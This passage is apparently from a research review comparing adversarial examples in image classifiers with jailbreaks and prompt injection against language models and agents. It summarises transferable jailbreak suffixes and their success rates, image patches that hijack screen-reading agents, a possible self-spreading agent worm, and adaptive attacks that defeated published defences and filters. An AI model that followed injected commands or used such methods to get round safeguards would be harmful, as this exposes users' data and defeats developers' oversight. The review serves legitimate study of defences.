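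In the first test, the researchers optimised a string on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2-Chat, another open chatbot. The best earlier method had worked on 98% and 35%, respectively.

They then made strings using only open models and tried them on commercial chatbots whose internals they could not see. These are the success rates over 388 harmful requests:

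| Chatbot | Request alone | Best short string | At least one of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The rates are not fully comparable. Zou and colleagues checked eight answers from PaLM 2 for each request and counted a success if any complied. They suspected that GPT-3.5 did badly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and adversarial examples transfer especially well between a model and one trained to imitate it. Claude 2's low rate may have been partly due to a filter that screened requests before they reached the model. The researchers warned the companies before publishing and expected the published examples to stop working, so the table is evidence that attacks transferred in 2023, but it doesn't measure how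 vulnerable current chatbots are.

### What carries over from image classifiers

Under the standard rules, someone attacking an image classifier looks for

a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Someone trying to jailbreak a model looks for

any text z such that f(z) belongs to H

where H is the set of outputs that the developers want the model never to produce. Gradients can guide both searches, and the results of both can transfer to models the attacker has never seen. As with image attacks, a search can also go on too long. In one of the experiments by Zou and colleagues, transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined, as the string became too closely fitted to the models used to make it.

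The second problem has no starting point x, label y or limit ε. For classifiers, the limit keeps the original label valid, since an attacker without one could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. If an output is unacceptable whatever the user typed, there is no label to preserve, so the limit is unnecessary.

Searching for an adversarial input is harder in text than in images. An attacker can change a pixel slightly but can only replace a token with a different one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens. A gradient describes the effect of very small changes, so it only roughly predicts the effect of replacing a whole token. This is the main reason the earlier text attacks did so badly.

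According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, automated attacks on image classifiers are much stronger than anything a person could draw by hand, but the strongest attacks on language models often come from people. These attacks use role play, persuasion or a conversation over several turns, none of which a program can easily optimise. In Zou and colleagues' own experiment, one of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, and got nearly all of them answered.

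Some of the computed strings were also partly readable. They contained phrases that amounted to instructions about how to begin the reply, although the search had started from arbitrary text. Other strings had much less structure. A computed jailbreak can, it seems, work partly through instructions, as a handwritten one does. The perturbations in image attacks, by contrast, usually mean nothing to a person.

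It is still unclear whether the underlying cause is the same. Zou and colleagues mention the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues found in image data as a possible explanation for transfer, but they did not test this explanation on language models.

### Does the realism objection still apply?

Gilmer and colleagues had asked researchers to name at least one real product with an attacker who fits the rules assumed in their research. Jailbreaks easily meet this demand, since people were persuading ChatGPT to break its rules before anyone computed a string that made it do so. In the 2018 taxonomy, a jailbreak is a content-constrained input. The user must convey her request but can word it however she likes, and she doesn't need stealth because nobody else is looking.

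An attacker using prompt injection also has to deliver some content, in this case a command. If no person will read the page or email, the attacker can write the command openly. If the user might read it, it also has to look innocent, which makes the attack non-suspicious in the taxonomy's terms. The attacker doesn't need a copy indistinguishable from an original in either case.

| | Attack under the standard rules | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
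|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider | The user | A third party |
| Limit on the input | A small change to a random example | None | The parts of a page, file or message that she controls |
| Success | A wrong label | An output that the developers forbid | An action or answer that the user did not ask for |
| Need for stealth | Assumed | None | Depends on whether a person will look |

One assumption behind the taxonomy doesn't hold for language models. Gilmer and colleagues equated the attacker's success with a labelling error, but a language model can fail in how it acts on an input it has understood. A jailbroken model may have understood the request, and an assistant that obeys a hidden command has read the command correctly.

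Part of the realism objection still applies to jailbreaks. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can simply knock it down. Similarly, someone with a harmful question can in many cases use a search engine instead of a jailbreak. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) note in *MIP against Agent* that it is still unclear whether harmful text from a model adds much to the risk from what is already on the internet. A user with the right skills can also download an open model and train it not to refuse. How much a jailbreak matters therefore depends on how much more the guarded model can do than these alternatives. The objection does not apply to a model that can do harmful work no other source could help with.

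It is weaker still against prompt injection. A stranger who wants somebody's private emails cannot look them up. She could send a phishing message, but that works only if the user makes a mistake, whereas a prompt injection can succeed even if the user makes none.

One reason to compute a meaningless string, even though half a minute of rewording also works, is that the skilled work of finding it has to be done only once. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that a universal attack can spread widely, because the people who copy it need no access to the model and no knowledge of how it works.

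### Attacks through images

An attacker can use images to avoid the difficulty of searching through text. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) reports that adversarial images can act as universal jailbreaks, and that they are easy to construct because the space of images is continuous and has many dimensions.

A user who wants to jailbreak a chatbot with an image doesn't need to keep the perturbation small, and can even upload a picture of pure static. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise. They set no meaningful limit on the change and reported its size only to show how easy the attack was.

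Small changes become useful again when the attacker and the user are different people. Aichberger and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer for their user by taking screenshots, clicking and typing. An attacker cannot edit the screenshot but may control part of the screen, such as a picture in a social media post or a desktop wallpaper. If the agent's screenshot includes that picture, it can make the agent output a harmful program instead of continuing with its task.

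The researchers used an l_∞ limit, as in the early work on image classifiers, but their attack had more to contend with:

- The attacker can change only the pixels inside her own picture.
- Each change must be a whole step on the 0-to-255 scale, so that it survives in an ordinary image file. The smallest perturbations in the 2017 attacks on Atari players would have failed this test.
- The agent's software shrinks or stretches the screenshot before the model sees it, and the perturbation has to survive that.
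- The agent also uses a program that marks buttons and text on the screen, and the altered picture must not change those marks.

The attack requires access to the model's parameters. Aichberger and colleagues report that it worked with user requests and screen layouts they had not used to make the pictures, including when an agent came across a picture in the middle of a harmless task. They also describe a possible worm, in which the harmful program shares the post containing the picture and other people's agents may see it and share it again.

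The attacker here has a plausible reason to be subtle, since the user or the website might notice a visible command, and filters are getting better at catching malicious text. This is probably the closest anyone has come to the example that Gilmer and colleagues could not find, but it does not quite match, because the attacker chooses the picture and nobody compares it with an original. Any picture that looks ordinary will do, and a small ε is a convenient way to keep it looking ordinary. An attacker who had to tamper with an image that its owner knows well, such as a company's own logo, would fit the small-perturbation rules better.

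*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such attacks have real consequences. The researchers trained image patches to inject commands into computer-using agents and placed them on web pages they controlled and on a local copy of a public website. They followed each attack from the screenshot, through the model's output, to the action on the computer. Over 600 cases and five models, the attack succeeded at every stage 20.3% of the time, although the most lenient of their three measures gave 84.5%. A test based only on the model's output could therefore greatly overstate the danger of an attack. A success rate of one in five is still high for an agent with access to private files. The experiment did not require the patches to be subtle.

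### Security, abuse or accident?

Prompt injection is a security problem in the terms that Amodei and colleagues used, because an outsider turns a legitimate system against its user.

A jailbreak is a security problem because the user attacks a legitimate system, and it is also abuse because she does so to get help with something harmful. The criminal in the 2016 paper had to train his own hacking program, but someone with a working jailbreak can use a system that a company has built and tried to guard. Someone who downloads an open model and trains it to stop refusing already controls the system, so that is only abuse.

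It is unclear whether the resulting harm is also an accident under the 2016 definition, which combined poor design with harmful and unexpected results. Suppose an assistant reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends its user's files to a stranger. The result is harmful, but it is less clearly unexpected, because programmers were describing prompt injection publicly in 2022. A company that now gives an agent both private files and unvetted web pages to read can hardly call such an attack unexpected. But the more foreseeable the attack, the stronger the case that the design was poor, as the definition also requires.

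A more useful test is whether the same weakness could do harm without an attacker. Suppose a colleague's email asks the user to "please forward this to the whole team." The assistant reads the email and forwards a confidential attachment without checking with the user. It has failed in the same way as before, by treating text it was reading as an order from its user. This is an accident on any reading of the 2016 paper, and fixing the cause would prevent both accidental harm and harm from attacks.

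Computed strings mostly fail this test. A string optimised against a particular model will practically never turn up by chance, so the harm it causes seems to be a security problem. Plain-language jailbreaks are less clear-cut, because a novelist might set up a role play in good faith and receive dangerous advice that the model would normally withhold.

Even the computed strings have something in common with the accidents on the 2016 list. One source of those accidents was training data that did not cover the situations a system would meet. Similarly, Zou and colleagues observe that safety training mostly prepares models for people who try to trick them by hand, and they suspect it may not be enough against automated attacks.

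The distinction between accidents and attacks would matter less if the stakes were high enough. Carlini and colleagues point out that some alignment researchers think sufficiently advanced models must be aligned to avoid an existential catastrophe. If those researchers are right, an attack that made such a model misaligned even once could be devastating.

### A problem that is harder to define

Gilmer and colleagues had complained that researchers were studying a precise game with no real attackers. Rando and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint about language models, where the attackers are real but the problem is vague. They argue that the problem has become harder to define, solve and evaluate. A 2025 workshop version of their paper was titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. The version for a 2026 conference has a blunter title, which states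 that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress". Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the paper, as he did both 2023 papers on models trained to refuse.

Their main point about definition is that nobody has formally defined a harmful output. Anyone can check whether a classifier labeled a cat as guacamole. It is harder to judge whether an output is harmful when the model repeats a harmful passage the user has just typed in, since the user has learned nothing new. Carlini and colleagues counted an output as toxic if it contained a listed word, and one of their successful attacks produced a reply in which Vicuna swore and then said it was kidding.

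Researchers have since turned to other language models as judges, and Rando and colleagues list several problems with this. Judges often count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. An attack can also fool both the judge and the model. Human judges are imperfect too, because people without expert knowledge cannot tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

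A judge can also overstate the effectiveness of a defence that works in a similar way. Suppose 1,000 attacks produce 500 harmful answers, and the judge detects 90% of those. The measured success rate of the attacks is 45%, while the true rate is 50%. If the developers then add a filter that uses the same judge to block harmful answers, it removes the 450 that the judge detects and lets the other 50 through. The measured success rate falls to zero, while the true rate is 5%.

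Results are also hard to compare over time. Companies update their chatbots without announcing every change, so two teams that test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems. Researchers who studied image classifiers could usually download the same one and run the same attack.

Rando and colleagues also discuss replies to their argument, including that the problems only look harder because researchers have stopped simplifying them. Researchers could have defined a toy version of jailbreaking, for instance by letting the attacker add only a fixed number of words, but they chose to deal with real attackers, who have no such limit. On this view, the work became less precise because researchers took the earlier criticism seriously.

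Another reply is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images. A chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas an image classifier has to recognise real guacamole without ever calling a cat guacamole. Zou and colleagues had made a similar point in 2023. They described the rules of their attack as more clear-cut than those of earlier text attacks, because no change to the wording should ever make a model produce harmful content.

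Rando and colleagues answer that a user can split a harmful request into innocent questions and combine the answers. No single answer belongs to the forbidden set H, but together they may be as useful to the user as a forbidden one. If the developer made the model refuse all the innocent questions too, it would be useless to chemists or security engineers who ask them for good reasons.

The two positions are partly compatible. Jailbreaks are simpler than image attacks in that nobody has to decide which changes the attacker may make to the input, but their outputs are more complicated to judge because somebody has to decide what counts as harm. The complaint about vague definitions is also much stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injection. Whether an agent sent an email that its user did not ask for is a matter of fact, and Rando and colleagues acknowledge that the goal of a prompt injection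 is often clear. The difficulty with prompt injection is practical, since a fair test needs realistic tools, accounts and websites for the agent to use.

They recommend that each paper state whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding. They accept a vague notion of harm in studies of real vulnerabilities if the danger is obvious. For scientific work, they want narrow, formal problems like the small-perturbation game, and they warn that researchers who cannot solve those have little hope of solving the broader ones. This warning assumes that the narrow problems are easier versions of the broad ones, which may not be true. A developer can suspend a suspicious account or require the user's approval before an agent sends a file, and neither measure requires a model that resists every small perturbation.

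## Have defences improved, and can the measurements be trusted?

Defences against small perturbations have improved a lot since 2014, though slowly and with serious drawbacks. The best classifier for CIFAR-10 now labels about 75% of test images correctly under a standard set of attacks. That figure is fairly trustworthy, because researchers learned how to test defences after years of seeing them broken. Published figures for language models have been much less reliable. In 2025, researchers adapted their attacks to twelve published defences and got past all of them, most more than 90% of the time.

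### Training against the worst case

The adversarial training of 2014 used a one-step attack. In 2017, Madry and colleagues turned it into a min-max problem, which is still the basis of the strongest image defences. Let θ be the model's parameters, L the loss, and x an image with label y. The designers try to

minimise over θ the average of [the highest L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε]

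The inner problem is the attacker's and the outer one is the designer's. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe the usual recipe for CIFAR-10, where ε is 8/255:

1. Add a random change within the limit to each training image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises it.
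3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than 8/255 from its original value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Adjust θ to lower the loss on the altered images, then start again with new images.

A pixel with a brightness of 100 on the 0-to-255 scale can be changed to any value between 92 and 108. With the ten attack steps, each round of training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

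Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean photographs, although in 2014 it had seemed to improve accuracy on clean digits. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Under the max norm, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The gaps grow to 12.0 and 17.9 points against the best ordinary model of any design, but that partly reflects better designs and more data. One likely reason for the lower accuracy is that robust models can't rely on the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which help to classify clean images.

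### How a defence can hide its errors

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. An attack may miss the worst perturbation, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true figure. Suppose that for 60 of 100 images, some perturbation within ε makes the network misclassify the image. If a weak attack succeeds on only 25 of those images, the tester reports 75% robust accuracy when the true figure is 40%.

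Gradient masking, which OpenAI's researchers had described in 2017, weakens attacks in this way. For example, if a classifier rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of ten, an attack has no gradient to follow, but changing a pixel by 8 can still change its rounded value and cause an error.

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner called the wider phenomenon "obfuscated gradients" in 2018 and, as Yan and Yin recount, distinguished three forms of it. A step such as rounding can shatter the gradient, random choices inside the model can make it different on every run, and a very long computation can make it vanish or explode.

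An evaluator can check for gradient masking by comparing white-box and black-box attacks. The white-box attack should do at least as well, and if it does worse, the gradients it uses are misleading. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found that the white-box attack did worse against two of the defences it compared.

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluators in 2019. Its advice includes using adaptive attacks, trying several kinds of attack and checking that each has run long enough to converge, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings, grew out of the same concern about evaluation and became the standard test. One of the four needs no gradients, so masking is unlikely to inflate AutoAttack's results, according to *Salient Information Preserving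 Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). The main public leaderboard, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack and excludes defences that rely on randomness or on an optimisation loop at test time. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) explain in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that adaptive attacks often break such defences and that testing them properly takes considerable resources.

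A fixed package of attacks can still miss errors. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studied attacks that change only a few pixels. In its CIFAR-10 tests, a new attack broke 455 cases that the standard package for this setting missed, and the package broke 263 that the new attack missed, so using either one alone would have overstated the models' robustness.

### Eighteen broken defences

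Researchers learned to test this way by breaking one another's defences. In three papers between 2016 and 2018, the last with Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that 18 published defences were weaker than claimed.

Defensive distillation had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner developed new attacks that succeeded against it every time. In 2017, they bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

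Gilmer and colleagues attribute the detectors' failure to the order in which the attacker and defender act. A detector can learn the statistical pattern that a fixed attack leaves, but this doesn't help against an attacker who chooses an attack after the detector is built. The designers had tested their detectors as if the attacker had to choose first.

The third paper examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference accepted in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training.

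This record shows that an evaluation by a defence's own designers was weak evidence at the time that it worked, even after peer review. It doesn't show that every defence fails. Adversarial training gained its reputation because it held up when people tried to break it.

### Proofs instead of tests

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed on a given input, so a new attack can't overturn the result. For a linear classifier, the proof takes one line. If no input value can change by more than ε, the score can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier example with 150,528 values, that is about 10.5, so any image that scores more than that above the threshold is safe.

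Neural networks need a looser bound. In 2018 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the 2016 accident list, derived one of the first with Aditi Raghunathan and Percy Liang. It put an upper limit on the damage an attacker could do to a network with one hidden layer, and they trained the network to keep that limit low. On MNIST, they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the error rate above 35%. This kind of guarantee is strong, but this one covers only a small network and an easy task.

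Randomised smoothing extended certificates to ImageNet in 2019. The defender adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes at noise level σ, no change with an l_2 size below

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. This is the formula that Ford and colleagues used to link errors in noise to adversarial examples, turned into a guarantee. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the image is safe up to a distance of 0.64. (The defender estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee itself carries a small chance of error.)

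Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, who proved the result, certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, a change of that size alters each one by about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Certifying one image took 100,000 noisy copies of it. Huang, Chen and Lin note that certified defences still tend to be slow to run or weaker against actual attacks than adversarially trained models.

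### The current image records

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) has the highest scores on RobustBench. It still led all four lists when Bunzel compared them in July 2026, and the leaderboard's newest models also dated from 2024.

| Benchmark and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞, ε = 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
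| CIFAR-10, l_2, ε = 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), l_∞, ε = 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, l_∞, ε = 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

For the same model, the gap between clean and robust accuracy is 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on ImageNet under the max norm. Robust accuracy depends heavily on ε. A 2026 model by Huang, Chen and Lin scores 72.03% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and 91.74% at ε = 2/255.

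The method that set the records might have introduced gradient masking. Amini and colleagues took models that were already adversarially trained and added an operation that replaces any internal value close to its average with that average. Within that band the gradient is zero. They also chose the band's width to maximise measured robustness while keeping clean accuracy. AutoAttack's gradient-free attack offers some protection against a false result, and the possible exaggeration is limited because, without the added operation, the CIFAR-10 model already scored 73.71% and the ImageNet model 59.56%.

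Small differences between scores can also be due to chance. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists an ImageNet model at 62.3% that appears to be the same one that scored 59.56% before the operation was added. The 62.3% figure comes from 1,000 test images, so chance alone can move it by about three points either way.

Much of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from training on more images, most of them made by image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million of these to reach 74% robust accuracy in 2024, up from the previous record of 71%. They then fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% with more computing. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. Their best model had used a little over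 10^21. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude is uncertain, but it makes a solution through scale alone look implausible.

Part of the remaining gap on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from a fault in the test. In a small trial, people labelled only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the attack had changed roughly one in ten so much that the original label no longer fitted. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target. The best model scores about 75%, which is about 15 points below people.

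Reznik and colleagues tested whether models with high robustness scores classify images as people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of other people matched them at least 85% of the time.

The classifiers average 50% by design, since two models that disagree on every image can't both be right. The design did allow one of the four to do clearly better than the others, but none did. A fairer comparison used 17 robust models that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that robust models have moved closer to human judgement, but a search that isn't limited to a small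 ε still finds many places where they differ from it.

### Superhuman Go programs

Models might stop making both ordinary and adversarial errors if they became good enough at their tasks. Go is a favourable test of this idea because the rules are fixed and the best programs are far stronger than any person. These programs also learn by playing against themselves, so they train against an opponent that plays to win.

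In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, though it loses to amateurs. It wins by leading KataGo into positions where a group of stones forms a ring, which KataGo misjudges. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. Giving KataGo more time to search ahead made the attack less effective but did not stop it.

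In a 2024 follow-up, researchers again including Gleave tried three defences: training the program on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions, training it repeatedly against new adversaries, and switching to a different type of neural network. Some of the defended programs withstood the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against it. Most of the new attacks were variants of the same ring.

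Superhuman average skill does not guarantee reliability in the worst case. Self-play didn't help enough because the opponent shared KataGo's blind spots and so never exploited them. The experiments favoured the attacker, who could play a huge number of practice games against a copy of the program. Real attackers seldom have that kind of access, except to models whose parameters are public.

### Language model defences under adaptive attack

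In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defences of language models against jailbreaks and prompt injections, much as the 2018 audit had re-tested defences of image classifiers. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the twelve defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's computing because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. In some tests the attacker also saw a filter's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers took their definition of success from each defence's original evaluation. For jailbreaks, success meant a harmful answer. For prompt injections, it meant an unauthorised action, a fixed phrase or a switch to the attacker's task. The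 researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had just exploited flaws in the scoring.

Two defences that work by adding or repeating instructions let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against a model trained to ignore injected commands from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four filters still let through 71% of adaptive attacks. The tests differed, so these numbers can't be used to rank the defences.

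More than 500 people also took part in a contest to break some of the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each. This doesn't mean that a typical attacker would succeed in all of them.

Because automated attacks on language models are slow and unreliable, defenders have often tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues consider this practice worse than that of image research a decade earlier. Rando and colleagues write that none of the usual defences for language models produces a system whose security anyone can formally analyse.

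Testing has started to account for attackers who adapt to defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) lets its attacker refine each attack against the specific defence over up to ten rounds. It also cites a separate study that bypassed all eight prompt injection defences it examined. Ten rounds is a small number, though, so the resulting success rates are weak evidence of how well a more patient attacker would do.

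### Larger models and longer thinking

Size alone has not made language models reliably robust. Nikolaus Howe and colleagues at FAR.AI tested models of different sizes on classification tasks such as spam detection, where an attack succeeded if the model gave the wrong label. They also varied how much computing attackers and defenders could use. Without safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool, although they learned more from each adversarial example during adversarial training. In every model tested, attackers gained more from extra computing than defenders did, but the trends did not rule out that very large models might eventually reverse this.

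Giving models more time to reason before they answer looks more promising. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers including Wojciech Zaremba, who had co-written the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, tested this approach while varying both the attacker's resources and the amount of reasoning. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer, with no adversarial training. An attack usually counted as successful if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on a task with a clear correct answer. Longer reasoning helped less with harmful requests where the rules were open to interpretation.

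Reasoning alone is not a sufficient defence. One of the filters that Nasr and colleagues defeated was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model. Their attacks on the model and filter together succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Filters on inputs and outputs

Companies also use separate classifiers to block harmful requests to a model and harmful answers from it. The best-documented are Anthropic's, which cover a narrow set of dangerous subjects, mainly chemical and biological weapons. They were not among the twelve defences in the 2025 re-test.

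In early 2025, Anthropic reported cutting the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. The model's refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day for a service with ten million harmless daily requests. Running the model also took 23.7% more computing.

Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack the system. Over more than 3,000 hours, none of the 183 people who attacked an earlier prototype found a single jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable. When Anthropic put the later version, which used less computing power, online as a public challenge, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

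These drawbacks have since shrunk. In January 2026, Anthropic described a new version that refuses about 0.05% of real traffic. It runs a check that uses little compute on every conversation, and a more demanding one only on those that look suspicious. Anthropic made all of these measurements on its own product, though the outside attackers had a financial reason to try hard.

### Prompt injection rates

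Some developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, in which an attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's harmful instruction. The success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred.

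If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have a 99% chance of at least one success. The measured figure was lower, which suggests that the model consistently resisted attacks in some scenarios and was much weaker in others. The 4.7% average alone would not show this difference or the effect of repeated attempts.

The results also depend on where the agent works. In Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts never succeeded against the model in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them. An attacker has many more places to put instructions when the agent has to read whatever appears on a screen.

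### Expensive attacks or impossible ones?

Rando and colleagues report that some researchers think a system of several imperfect defences may be secure enough. If three filters each stop 90% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, one attack in 1,000 gets through all three. But filters trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. If half of the attacks that pass one filter also pass the next, one in 40 gets through. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when they combined several filters, though they accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

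Measurements of how long attacks take support the view that layered defences help. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later. In the same report, the Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, which is the best evidence for the opposing view.

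Seven hours of expert work would deter a casual attacker but not a state or a well-funded criminal group. For prompt injection, the number of targets matters as much as the effort. An email that works on one assistant in a hundred will probably fail against a particular person, but if it is sent to 100,000 assistants, it will succeed about 1,000 times.

The two sides also measure different things. Adaptive evaluations usually give the attacker unlimited attempts and leave out account bans, human monitoring and quick repairs, which do much to make real attacks difficult. Company evaluations may include some of these, but they stop after a fixed number of hours or attempts, while a determined attacker can keep going. The evidence for layered defences is therefore strongest where a failed attempt has consequences for the attacker and a single success does limited harm. It is much weaker where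 the attacker can practise on a copy of the system or where even one success would be unacceptable.
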